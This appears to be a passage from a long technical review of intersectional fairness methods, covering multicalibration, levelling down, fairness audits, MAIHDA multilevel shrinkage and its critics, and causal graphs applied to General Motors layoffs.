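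The training method starts by predicting 50 percent for everyone. It then searches for a group, and a predicted value within that group, where the average prediction is too far from the actual rate, and shifts those people's predictions by the difference. It repeats this search and correction until it finds no more such cases.

Suppose an analyst wants to predict each applicant's chance of selection in the hiring example, and C contains only men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. For simplicity, treat the selection rate of each intersecting group as the true chance of each of its members. The loop might run as follows, with the total squared error (the sum over all applicants of the squared gap between prediction and true chance) starting at 13.5:

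| Correction | Change in prediction | Total squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% to 42.5% | 11.25 |
| Men | 50% to 55% | 9.75 |
| Black applicants at 42.5% | to 20% | 4.69 |
| White applicants at 42.5% | to 50% | 3.00 |
| Black applicants at 55% | to 45% | 1.00 |
| White applicants at 55% | to 60% | 0 |

The first correction worsens the prediction for white women, which was already correct at 50 percent. The total error still falls, and a later correction restores their prediction.

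The loop must stop because each correction reduces the total squared error, which can't fall below zero. Shifting n people's predictions by the average gap d reduces this error by n × d². If every prediction starts at 50 percent, none can be off by more than half, so the error for N people starts at no more than N/4. If every correction closes a gap of at least 5 percentage points for at least 5 percent of the population, there can be no more than 2,000 corrections, however many groups C contains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar limit for the realistic case, in which the algorithm has only estimates of the true rates. Finding the next group to correct can still take a long time, and they show that this is generally as hard as Kearns and colleagues' audit.

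The loop reached the intersecting groups here even though they were not in C, because the first two corrections had given men and women different predictions. That will not always happen. In Kearns and colleagues' toy case, where every single-attribute rate is 50 percent, the loop would stop immediately and predict a 50 percent chance for Black women, even though the classifier accepts none of them. Adding the intersecting groups to C solves this problem.

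Multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can come within 6α of the mean squared error of the best predictor in any chosen class. Corrections that change an existing predictor a great deal also make it more accurate. Equalising outcomes has no such guarantee, because an accurate predictor will give groups different averages when their true rates differ.

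For the same reason, multicalibration does not reduce a disparity in the data. A predictor that gives Black women a 20 percent chance of selection is calibrated for this employer. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their standard does not address unfair data, and they accept that equalising rates may sometimes be a justified correction for past discrimination. They also describe a case where equalising rates would do harm. Tay-Sachs, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so lowering their predicted risk to match everyone else's would mislead them about their health.

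### Reaching parity by making groups worse off

A weakness of all the parity standards is that they allow levelling down, which means reaching equality by making better-off groups worse off without helping the worst-off. An employer can satisfy the standards perfectly by cutting every group's selection rate to 20 percent and hiring 80 white men, 60 white women, 40 Black men and, as before, 20 Black women.

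A worst-group standard avoids this by looking only at the group with the lowest rate and asking whether it has risen. The table compares the original employer with the one that redistributed its places and the one that levelled down:

| Measure | Original | Redistributed | Levelled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest subgroup violation | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Differential fairness, ε | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0 |
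| Lowest group rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Only the last row shows that nothing has changed for Black women. But a worst-group standard ignores everyone else. It would count a rise to 21 percent for Black women as progress even if the rate for white men rose to 90 percent.

An employer with 500 jobs to fill has little reason to level down, because any job it takes from one group goes to another. Leveling down is a greater danger when the benefit is not in fixed supply, as with correct medical diagnoses, because a hospital can equalize its error rates across groups by making more mistakes with the patients it used to diagnose well.

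Some versions of differential fairness encouraged making a classifier worse for everyone. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) credits Morina and colleagues with extending the ratio to error rates in 2019. In *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023), Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues noticed that the version for false positives can improve when false positive rates rise in every group. For example, rates of 10 and 20 percent have a ratio of 2, while rates of 40 and 50 percent have a ratio of 1.25. Maheshwari and colleagues instead compare the shares of people in each group whom the classifier gets right.

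That repair does not remove the problem. In their example, one classifier correctly identifies 50 percent of qualified people in the worst-off group and 60 percent in the best-off, and another identifies 65 and 95 percent. The second is better for both groups, but its ε is 0.38 and the first's is only 0.18, so the first counts as fairer under differential fairness.

Their experiments suggest that levelling down is common. They trained classifiers to detect smiles in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, and compared groups defined by four attributes, including sex and pale skin. A standard classifier had a false positive rate of 8 percent for the best-off group and 36 percent for the worst-off. FairGrad, a method that adjusts the weight of each group during training, had rates of 14 and 39 percent. It was worse for both groups, yet its ε was slightly lower, at 0.34 instead of 0.36.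 The changes in ε and in the worst-off group's rate are both within the variation between training runs, but the harm to the best-off group is clear. Another method, which trains the classifier against a second network that predicts the protected attributes, improved the rates to 7 and 32 percent, so levelling down is avoidable.

Adding attributes made it harder to help the worst-off group. On CelebA, the best method improved that group's result over the standard classifier by 0.26 with one protected attribute and by 0.03 with four. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the decline to having fewer training examples in each group. They also point out that overall accuracy barely reflects the harm, because most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group.

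They propose a combined score:

unfairness = α × (1 − worst group's performance) + (1 − α) × (gap between worst and best)

The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 the score depends only on the worst-off group, and at 0 it is meant to rank classifiers in the same order as differential fairness. They recommend 0.75 where mistakes harm some groups more than others, 0.25 where the law requires similar rates, and 0.5 otherwise.

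The formula they print for the gap has an error. It divides the best-off group's shortfall from perfect performance by the worst-off group's, and this ratio falls as the gap widens. Subtracting the ratio from 1 corrects this and reproduces the threshold they report for the two classifiers above. But under the corrected score, the classifier that is worse for both groups still ranks higher unless α is greater than about 0.81, which is higher than any weight they recommend. A score that combines the two aims can therefore still reward levelling down, so the rates for each group are a safer guide.

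*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is a result of mathematical convenience and has no social, legal or ethical justification. Improving a classifier for the worst-off group may require new data and more work, and the paper concedes that an already well-designed system can't always be improved in this way. The objection to levelling down is a good argument against using parity as the only target, but it doesn't show that gaps are unimportant. An auditor can require both a small gap and no loss for any group.

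### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Kearns and colleagues' game remains a standard reference. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends intersectional audits alongside the usual tests. Recent work has focused on making the search for the worst group reliable and on handling attributes that are not simple categories.

In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček and colleagues replaced the heuristic auditor with a solver that can prove it has found the worst group. Mixed-integer optimisation handles problems where some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 1 or a 0 for whether a group's definition includes "female". They also proved that the group with the largest subgroup violation is the one whose share of the accepted differs most from its share of the rejected. In the hiring example, white men make up 48 percent of those selected and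 32 percent of those rejected, a difference of 16 points. Black women make up 4 and 16 percent, a difference of 12 points. The ranking is the same as before because each difference is the violation divided by 0.5 × 0.5.

They tested the method on five prediction tasks using 2018 census survey data from California, each with 80,329 to 378,817 records. The number of groups ranged from 1,229 with four protected attributes to 56,008,799 with twelve. Training starts with no fairness constraints. Whenever the solver finds a promising classifier, a second search looks for a group whose violation exceeds the limit. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that group and tries again.

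It never needed more than 47 constraints, partly because of the weighting by size. With the usual limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population can't exceed the limit, whatever its error rate. Most of the 56 million groups must be far smaller than that, since the dataset had only 138,554 people.

Němeček and colleagues report a modest loss of accuracy compared with unconstrained training, and a negligible one on some tasks. Their classifiers met the limit almost exactly on the 10,000 training records and exceeded it on another 10,000, mostly by less than half the limit. On a task about public health insurance coverage, Kearns and colleagues' software, GerryFair, was less accurate and broke the limit even on its training data. In a separate comparison of audits, the solver consistently found groups with notably larger violations than GerryFair did, so GerryFair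 may certify a classifier as fair when it is not.

The two methods also differ in the groups they report. In data on travel times to work, the solver identified white women as the group with the largest disparity. When Němeček and colleagues searched for groups of the kind GerryFair uses, which depend on a weighted sum of attributes, they got a formula with 18 coefficients. A regulator or a court could act on the first result but could do little with the second. However, the solver is slow, and so far it can train only simple classifiers, such as linear scores and short lists of rules, within a few hours.

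The other recent approach adds a penalty to the training objective instead of a strict limit. Lee, Antonio and colleagues, in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), minimise

prediction error + λ × dependence between predictions and protected attributes

where λ (lambda) sets the importance of fairness. They measure dependence by distance covariance. This compares every pair of people and asks whether those who are further apart in their protected attributes also tend to be further apart in their predictions. It detects curved relationships as well as straight ones, and it can treat age as a number, so nobody has to decide where "old" begins. To cover intersecting groups, they join all the attributes into one list and measure its dependence with the predictions as a whole. A second version uses a measure of joint dependence among the predictions and all the attributes.

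Lee and colleagues use COMPAS to illustrate the need for parity across every intersecting group. Some earlier methods divided defendants into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. When Lee and colleagues equalised predictions across only those two categories, differences remained between men and women and among the various non-Caucasian groups. With the full penalty, the average predicted risk was similar for every combination of sex and ethnicity. They also applied the method to a large set of motor insurance claims. Insurers in the EU may not use gender to set prices, and the method accommodates this rule because it needs the protected attributes only during training.

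The penalty reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on λ. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing λ by comparing the groups' prediction distributions at different values. Unlike the solver, the penalty doesn't limit the gap for any particular group. It measures dependence over all pairs of people, and only 19 percent of the pairs in the hiring example would include a Black woman, so an analyst would still have to check the rate for Black women separately.

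## The case for group estimates that borrow strength from other groups

Checking Black women's selection rate separately works well enough when 100 of them have applied. If only ten apply and the employer selects two, the rate is still 20 percent, but its standard error is about 13 points. An additive model gives a steadier figure but assumes that Black women fare exactly as the separate effects of race and sex predict. Shrinkage is a compromise between the two. It moves the group's own rate towards what a wider model predicts, and moves it further when the group has little data. Statisticians say the estimate "borrows strength" because the wider model uses everyone else's records.

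Health researchers often do this with multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), a regression method that nests individuals in intersecting groups. The sociologist Clare Evans proposed it in a 2015 doctoral thesis at Harvard. It has since spread from epidemiology to other fields, including criminology (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025, *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*). "Discriminatory accuracy" means how well a person's group separates people who have an outcome, such as diabetes, from people who don't. It doesn't refer to discrimination in the legal sense.

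### Fitting the model

Multilevel models usually describe people in clusters, such as pupils in schools or residents in neighbourhoods. Evans treated each intersecting group as a cluster too, arguing that people in the same social position share an environment even if they never meet. Evans, Leckie and colleagues demonstrate the method in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA)* (2024), using simulated data for 33,000 adults. Two sexes, three racial or ethnic categories and four bands each of education, income and age make 384 groups. The outcome is HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar.

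The analyst first fits a null model, which contains the groups but not the attributes that define them:

yᵢⱼ = b₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome for person i in group j, and b₀ is an overall mean. uⱼ is the distance of the group's mean from b₀, and eᵢⱼ is the person's distance from the group's mean. The model assumes both distances follow normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the variance of each. In the tutorial's data, the variance is 9.33 between groups and 90.26 within groups.

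The variance partition coefficient (VPC) is the share of all variation that lies between groups:

VPC = 9.33 / (9.33 + 90.26) = 9.4 percent

The VPC is also the correlation between the outcomes of two people drawn at random from the same group. A VPC of 9.4 percent means that a person's group is a weak predictor of their blood sugar, because most of the variation is among people in the same group. The gaps between group averages can still be large when the VPC is low. Evans and colleagues cite a study of New York births in which the VPC for single babies was 2.9 percent, yet the predicted average birthweights of the highest and lowest groups differed by 388 grams.

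Next the analyst adds the attribute effects:

yᵢⱼ = b₀ + b₁x₁ⱼ + … + bₚxₚⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The x terms are 0/1 attributes, as in the additive regression, and carry only the subscript j because everyone in a group has the same values. Together with b₀, they give the additive prediction for the group, so uⱼ is now the group's deviation from that prediction, which is the interaction. The final estimate for the group is the additive prediction plus uⱼ.

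An ordinary regression with every interaction would need 384 coefficients for these groups. This model needs 13, plus the two variances. It also estimates a deviation for every group, including white men, whereas an ordinary regression measures every other group against one baseline group.

Once the attribute effects are in the model, the variance between groups falls from 9.33 to 0.80. The proportional change in variance (PCV) is the share of the between-group variation that the additive effects account for:

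PCV = (9.33 − 0.80) / 9.33 = 91.4 percent

The other 8.6 percent is left for interactions.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the model adds the effects on the log-odds scale, and the analyst converts the results back to percentages. Evans and colleagues do this for diabetes, which they define as a blood sugar reading above a threshold. Women have slightly lower odds of diabetes than men overall, but the group with the highest predicted rate, 40.5 percent, is Black women aged 60 or over with low-to-middle incomes who did not finish high school.

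*Using Multilevel Models for Intersectional Inequities Research (MAIHDA)* (Evans, 2026) gives an example from a 2015 American survey of 43,409 adults. National death rates from prescription opioids are highest among white people, men and the middle-aged. A MAIHDA analysis of 72 groups estimated that 13.0 percent of low-income white men aged 18 to 29 misused opioids, but so did 10.2 percent of high-income Black women of the same age. Misuse and death are different outcomes, so their patterns need not match. But the death rate for Black people was less than half the rate for white people, so it would not have led anyone to look at young, high-income Black women.

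### Shrinkage by hand

Suppose the variance between groups is 4 after the attribute effects, and the variance among individuals is 96. A group's raw deviation is its observed mean minus the additive prediction. The model multiplies this raw deviation by a weight:

weight = between-group variance / (between-group variance + individual variance / n)

where n is the number of people in the group. The last term, individual variance / n, is the variance that chance alone gives to the average of n people. In a group of 10 it is 9.6, so the weight is 4 / 13.6 = 0.29, and a raw deviation of −10 becomes about −2.9. In a group of 200 the chance variance is only 0.48, and the same raw deviation becomes about −8.9.

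| People in the group | Chance variance of the mean | Weight | A raw deviation of −10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0.04 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.29 | −2.9 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.50 | −5.0 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.89 | −8.9 |

When a group has very few people in the data, MAIHDA's estimate for it is close to the additive prediction. A group with nobody in the data gets exactly that prediction. For the smallest groups, MAIHDA therefore comes close to assuming that the effects of separate attributes add up, which is the assumption its users wanted to avoid.

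The pull can be much stronger than in this example. In the tutorial's data, the variance left between groups is so small that a group needs about 113 members (90.27 / 0.80) to keep half of its raw deviation. Only 107 of the 384 groups have 100 or more members. In the null model, a group needs only about ten members to keep half, but that model pulls every group towards the same overall mean. Evans and colleagues recommend pulling groups towards the additive prediction instead, because it is likely to be closer to the truth for a small group.

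The hiring example has too few groups for the method. Estimating the additive effects requires three of the four rates, which leaves only one for estimating how much groups deviate from the additive prediction. But suppose the standard deviation of these deviations, estimated from similar employers' records, is 5 percentage points. The model then estimates a selection rate of about 22 percent for the 100 Black women, close to the actual 20 percent. If only ten Black women had applied and the employer had selected two, the estimate would be about 30 percent.

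### Who bears the cost of shrinkage

On average, shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate. With variances of 4 and 96, the raw deviation of a group of ten typically misses the true deviation by 3.1 points, and the shrunken one misses it by 1.7. Shrinkage also reduces false positives. Testing 384 groups at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 19 apparent interactions by chance, even if there were none. Bell, Holman and Jones tested whether shrinkage guards against such findings in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* (2019). Evans, Leckie and Merlo later summarized the result by saying that shrinkage produces far fewer chance findings than ordinary regression does, though it does not always remove them completely.

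Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for some groups. If a group of ten has a true deviation of −6, its shrunken estimate is typically off by 4.3 points, while the raw figure is off by only 3.1. For groups of this size, the raw figure is better whenever the true deviation is larger than about 4.2 points in either direction, which under the model's assumptions is true of about 4 percent of them. Those are the groups whose situation is predicted worst by race, sex and the other attributes, so they are also the ones a study of interactions is meant to find.

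A group's weight also depends on how far the other groups deviate from the additive prediction. The formula treats every deviation as a draw from the same normal distribution, so where large deviations are rare, it attributes most of any large raw deviation to chance. If the additive prediction were exactly right for 383 of 384 groups and 10 points too high for the last, the variance of the true deviations would be about 100/384, or 0.26. With an individual variance of 96 and a raw deviation of −10, the exceptional group's estimated deviation would be about −3.5 if it had 200 members and −0.3 if it had ten. A group harmed by one employer's particular history, as Black women were at GM, could well be such an exception.

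Evans and colleagues discuss a similar case in the tutorial and warn that the VPC and PCV would hide the exceptional group. They advise analysts to look at each group's deviation, but the model has already shrunk these deviations. Their suggestion to publish each group's size and observed mean beside the model's estimate is more useful here, because readers can then see how far the model has moved each estimate. They also ask analysts to check whether the smallest groups all belong to one minority. If they do, the model will pull the estimates for that whole minority closer to the additive prediction than the estimates for other groups.

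### The dispute over the reference point

An interaction is a deviation from a reference point, and researchers disagree about which reference point MAIHDA uses. In *Math Versus Meaning in MAIHDA*, Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) accepted the method's estimates of group averages but objected to reading the deviations as interactions, because the model measures them from the averages of an artificial population in which all groups are the same size.

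One of their simulations had 100,000 people with five yes-or-no attributes, which makes 32 groups. Each attribute added 1 to the outcome, and having both the first and the second added another 1. Seventy percent of people had the first attribute and, independently, 70 percent had the second. The first attribute therefore raised the outcome by 2 for the 70 percent who had the second and by 1 for everyone else, an average of 1.7. An ordinary additive regression gives this average, but MAIHDA gives 1.5, which would be the average if only half the population had the second attribute.

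This changes the deviations, although each group's average outcome is the same in both analyses:

| First attribute | Second attribute | Deviation in ordinary regression | Deviation in MAIHDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +0.09 | +0.25 |
| Yes | No | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| No | Yes | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| No | No | +0.49 | +0.25 |

In the ordinary regression, the people with neither attribute stand out, but in MAIHDA all four deviations are the same size. A researcher could therefore name the group with the largest interaction only by using the ordinary regression.

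Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020), in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*, replied that MAIHDA does not always weight groups equally. In the null model, each group counts towards the overall mean in proportion to

1 / (between-group variance + individual variance / n)

If the groups are large or very different, the first term dominates and all groups count almost equally. If they are small and similar, the second term dominates and each group counts roughly according to its size, as in an ordinary regression. In the critics' simulation, even the smallest groups had more than 1,000 members, and the VPC was about 67 percent, compared with less than 5 percent in most published studies. Evans and colleagues reran the simulation with VPCs of 5 and 1 percent and with smaller samples. As the VPC and sample size fell, the overall mean in MAIHDA moved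 away from the equally weighted average of the groups, 2.75, and towards the average of all individuals, 3.39.

Evans and colleagues also built a constrained version of MAIHDA that uses the critics' reference point. It first fits an ordinary additive regression, then applies a multilevel model to what the regression leaves unexplained. On the simulated data, its deviations correlated at 0.87 with those of the original method, so the two could disagree somewhat about particular groups. On real data on the body mass index of 32,788 American adults in 384 groups, the correlation was 0.98, and they concluded that their earlier findings from these data would have been much the same.

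In their reply, Evans and colleagues made a good case that the choice seldom matters in surveys of ordinary size. It matters more in national register studies, where millions of records can make groups large enough to count almost equally. They also defended their reference point on principle, because an average over all individuals mostly describes the majority. But they accepted that neither average is wrong in itself and that the choice depends on the research question.

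The critics changed their view after running more extensive simulations comparing MAIHDA with other methods. In 2020 they had recommended ordinary regression, perhaps with a penalty on the coefficients to cope with small groups. *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach* (Evans, Borrell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that by 2022 three of them, Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, were calling MAIHDA "the preferred unbiased method" for estimating many intersecting groups from smaller samples. They were endorsing it for estimating each group's outcome, which doesn't settle their original complaint about what the deviations mean.

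Nasir Bashir, of the Biostatistics Unit at the University of Cambridge, similarly argues that shrunken estimates are unbiased for a hypothetical population that the model describes, so researchers should be careful about applying them to the population they observed. The same results may also have equally valid explanations that are not intersectional. Bashir does not simply oppose the method, and has a forthcoming paper with Merlo and Leckie on using multilevel models to rank groups, listed on the University of Bristol's publications page, *Intersectional MAIHDA*.

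### Whether the model uses race and sex twice

Wilkes and Karimi (2024), in *What does the MAIHDA method explain?*, objected to the structure of the model. MAIHDA uses race and sex to define the groups and then again as explanatory variables. An ordinary regression could not do this, because a full set of group indicators already contains all the information about race and sex. The separate coefficients would then have no unique values, a problem called perfect collinearity. Wilkes and Karimi argued that race and sex belong to individuals, and that moving the groups to a second level of the model only displaces the collinearity. They also found it tautological to build groups out of attributes and then use those attributes to explain why the groups differ. They saw the large fall in between-group variance as a "red flag" and preferred ordinary regression with interaction terms.

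Evans and colleagues answered that the attributes in MAIHDA describe groups rather than individuals, because everyone in a group shares them. They compared the attributes to air pollution in a study of neighbourhoods, which can explain differences between neighbourhoods but isn't expected to explain differences between people in the same one. Adding race and sex to the model therefore cannot reduce the variance within groups, although Wilkes and Karimi had treated this as a fault. The variance between groups does fall, as expected if most inequality is additive, which is what published studies usually find.

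The collinearity does no harm, but this depends on an assumption. Suppose every group of women scores 5 points below the matching group of men. If each group had its own unrestricted coefficient, an analyst could assign the 5 points to sex, or to each group of women separately, and the model would fit equally well. MAIHDA assumes that the groups' deviations from the additive prediction scatter around zero, so it penalizes large deviations. It therefore assigns the shared 5 points to sex and leaves only the remainder to particular groups. The division into additive and interaction parts is partly a result of this penalty, and it cannot show whether sexism works in the same way for all of those women.

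Evans and colleagues use "explains" only to mean that an attribute accounts for variance statistically, and they present MAIHDA as a descriptive method that implies nothing about causes. They point out that the regression Wilkes and Karimi prefer also separates additive effects from interactions, so that part of the objection applies to it as well.

### Newer tests and extensions

*Conducting Intersectional Quantitative Analysis with MAIHDA for Education Research* (Van Dusen, Nissen and colleagues, 2025) compared MAIHDA with ordinary regression, using data on 9,672 physics students at 40 institutions. MAIHDA gave more precise results for 95 of the 106 intersecting groups. This is weaker support for the method than it sounds, because shrinkage tends to narrow the margin of error even when it moves an estimate away from the truth.

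Tests of accuracy are more informative. Van Dusen and colleagues report that, in their earlier study, MAIHDA was more accurate for groups with as few as 10 members than ordinary regression was when restricted to groups of at least 20. In the critics' 2022 simulations, the estimates also remained accurate with an average of only 10.4 people per group. According to the tutorial, researchers have not yet thoroughly investigated how far that result generalises.

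Other researchers have extended the model to repeated measurements of the same people. *How do immigration background, racism, socioeconomic circumstances and gender intersect to influence adolescent mental well-being?* follows young people in London. Its model nests measurements within each person, and people within intersecting groups. It treats schools as a separate set of clusters, since one school contains many groups and members of one group attend many schools. This structure lets the researchers estimate how much of the variation in well-being lies between individuals, groups and schools.

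Researchers have also used MAIHDA to study biased test questions. Psychologists say a question is biased in this sense, or shows differential item functioning (DIF), if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *A Novel Method for Detecting Intersectional DIF* adapts MAIHDA to find questions that work differently for particular combinations of attributes. A recent review, *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), identifies steadier estimates when there are many groups as the main benefit of this kind of model. It also notes that the model pulls estimates for the smallest groups most strongly towards the additive prediction, so a question that is unfair only to a small group could still go undetected.

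Machine-learning researchers sometimes shrink towards a cruder target. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures whether software's explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable for every intersecting group. It pulls each group's score towards the average of everyone with the same true label, using the weight n / (n + λ), where λ is a number the analyst chooses. If an auditor applied this formula to selection rates, a group of ten with a rate of 20 percent would get an estimate of 35 percent if λ were 10 and the overall rate were 50 percent. Shrinking towards this target removes part of the disadvantage that race and sex predict separately, as well as part of the interaction. *MESD* then gives extra weight to comparisons that involve the worst-scoring groups, but only after the shrinkage, which may already have lifted a small group out of that category.

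### Predicting for Black women from other people's records

Borrowing strength relies on data from other groups being informative about the group in question. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested this in an early experiment with small neural networks and 2018 census survey data from California. They trained each network on people from one of four groups and tested it on Black women, keeping the number of training records equal. The networks predicted a person's income, whether they had public health insurance, and whether their commute took more than 20 minutes.

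They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 50 percent. The table shows the AUC for Black women, with margins of error of 1 or 2 points:

| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
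|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

(The second row is the dataset ACSPublicCoverage. The paper's text once names ACSMobility in its place, but the table and the discussion of the results are about public coverage.)

For income, it made little difference which group's records the network was trained on. For travel time, training on white men's records lowered performance by 8 points. The insurance results are less clear, because training on Black women's records gave only a 1-point advantage over training on Black men's, which is within the margin of error.

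Wang and colleagues then tested whether a mixture of Black men and white women could make up the difference on the last two tasks. They chose the mixture that worked best for Black women, then replaced some of its members with Black women while keeping the total constant. On the insurance task, the replacement hardly helped, so the network could learn most of the relevant patterns from the other two groups. On the travel time task it did help, which suggests that some patterns were specific to Black women, although the researchers call these results "somewhat noisy". Even the mixture without Black women depended on their data, because the researchers used a separate set of Black women's records to choose the proportions.

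The experiment tests less than MAIHDA does, because AUC depends only on the order in which a network ranks people. A network could rank Black women perfectly by their chance of having insurance and still overestimate each chance by 20 percentage points. Learning from Black men and white women may therefore help a network rank Black women without giving the right average for the group.

Wang and colleagues also warn against reading the result as a finding about society, writing that "mathematical structure in no way implies societal structure". The success on the insurance task does not mean that Black women's access to insurance is a blend of Black men's and white women's. The same features, such as income or age, could predict coverage in all three groups even if different institutions and rules had produced each group's circumstances.

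## The case for modelling how the disadvantage was caused

Even an accurate estimate of a group's rate doesn't show what caused it. Supporters of causal modelling argue that an analysis can account for a group's history only by modelling the process that produced the outcomes. Such a model can also predict what would have happened under a different process, which a table of rates cannot.

### Graphs, paths and interventions

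A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Each variable also has an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes, plus a random term for everything the graph leaves out.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) criticises the usual analysis of a standard example, a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, draws an arrow from sex to admission for the direct effect, and a path from sex through department choice to admission for the indirect effect. Department choice is a mediator,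 a variable on the path between a cause and its outcome.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. We can isolate the direct effect in the mathematics department by imagining that we make everyone apply there and then change only the sex they report on the form. We can find the total effect by imagining that we change sex earlier, so that the choice of department can change too.

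Lawyers make a similar distinction between treating people differently because of an attribute (disparate treatment) and applying a neutral rule that falls harder on one group (disparate impact). *FairPFN* (2025) describes a framework by Plečko and Bareinboim whose measures of direct, indirect and spurious effects are meant to match these doctrines. A spurious effect is an association between the attribute and the outcome that arises because something else is connected to both. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII forbids an employer to let sex be even one of several motivating factors, so the direct effect is at best an incomplete account of what the Act prohibits.

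### What intersectionality theory claims about causes

Social scientists had complained that it was hard to get testable predictions out of intersectionality theory. In *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) argued that some of the theory's characteristic claims are about cause and effect, and that causal graphs can state them precisely enough to test.

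One claim is that the effects of race and sex do not simply add. Read as a description, it compares the rates of four groups. Read causally, it compares what would happen to the same applications under four interventions. Let Y(r, s) be the selection rate if the employer took every applicant to be of race r and sex s. The claim is then

Y(Black, woman) − Y(white, woman) ≠ Y(Black, man) − Y(white, man)

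The cleanest test is an experiment in which researchers send employers similar applications, assign names at random to signal one of the four combinations, and compare the replies. With ordinary records, the analyst must also measure the other ways in which the applicants differ and decide which of them to hold constant. Holding a mediator constant removes part of the effect. Both designs need a lot of data, for the reasons Gelman gave. The analyst needs the equation as well as the causal graph to tell whether the effects of race and sex add, because the graph has one arrow from each in either case.

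An audit can mistake the sum of two separate effects for an interaction if it flags a combination whenever it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which examines how language models treat people with several identities, criticises audits of this kind. If the employer in the hiring example had selected 35 percent of Black women, exactly as the additive model predicts, such an audit would still flag them, because 35 percent is lower than the 50 percent for white women and the 45 percent for Black men. The audit can also miss a real interaction if one attribute helps and the other hurts.

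The other claim is that a combination of attributes can work like a switch, turning on a causal process that doesn't operate for anyone else, or turning one off. Before 1970, a white woman who applied to the General Motors plant could get a job making seats in the cushion room. A Black woman who applied could not get any production job. An analyst can test for a switch by estimating the effect of applying separately in each group and checking whether it is absent in one of them. This requires each group to include some people who applied and some who didn't. If Black women had stayed away because they expected a refusal, the analyst could not use the plant's records to estimate the effect of applying for them.

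### The General Motors layoffs as a graph

The simplest graph of the layoffs is a single chain:

race and sex → GM's hiring before 1970 → seniority → layoff

No arrow runs straight from race and sex to layoff, because the rule used only hiring dates. The appeal court's figures allow a rough calculation, if we assume that layoffs account for the whole fall in the workforce and that 155 of the original workers were Black women:

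| Hired | Black women laid off | Other workers laid off |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 May 1968 | 154 of 154 | 2,029 of 2,029 |
| Earlier | 0 of 1 | 0 of 6,377 |
| All workers | 154 of 155 (99%) | 2,029 of 8,406 (24%) |

An analyst who compares workers of equal seniority finds no disparity, because all the recent hires lost their jobs and none of the other workers did. An analyst who compares all the Black women with everyone else finds a gap of 75 points in job loss rates. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because the first comparison blocks the causal path through seniority and the second leaves it open.

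Both comparisons are weaker than they look. Only one Black woman, the janitor, had enough seniority to keep her job, so the data contain almost no evidence of how GM treated senior Black women. We know how it treated them only because the seniority rule was explicit. The 75 points measure the effect of exclusion only if nothing else explains the late hiring dates. The table also leaves out the Black women whom GM never hired, who had no job to lose in 1974.

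An analyst can use the graph, but not the table, to estimate what would have happened under different conditions. If GM had cut the same 2,183 jobs but drawn the names by lot, it would have laid off about 40 Black women instead of 154. The figure would also have been about 40 if GM had kept the seniority rule but the Black women's hiring dates had been spread out like everyone else's. Without either the earlier exclusion or the seniority rule, then, the disparity would have disappeared. The five women who sued raised the possibility of earlier hiring dates when they said they would have applied between 1965 and 1967. If the analyst sets their hiring dates to 1966 and applies GM's rule unchanged, they keep their jobs.

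We can't use statistics to decide which comparison measures unfairness. Seniority rewards long service and stops managers from choosing favourites, and someone who considers it a fair way to share out job losses has a reason to hold it constant. But if GM had denied Black women the chance to be hired in 1966, holding the hiring date constant treats the company's exclusion of them as a neutral fact about the workers. Judge Wangelin did not have to choose on the sex claim, because he denied that there was any earlier sex discrimination for seniority to pass on, which amounts to removing the first arrow from the graph.

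### Ranking people as if they all belonged to one group

*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) builds this moral choice into a method for ranking people, such as job applicants. The paper calls a mediator "resolving" if a decision may legitimately depend on it even though it produces disparities. Every other path from race or sex to a person's score counts as unfair. A mediator can be resolving for one attribute but not the other.

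Their basic model has two equations, one for the mediator X and one for the score Y:

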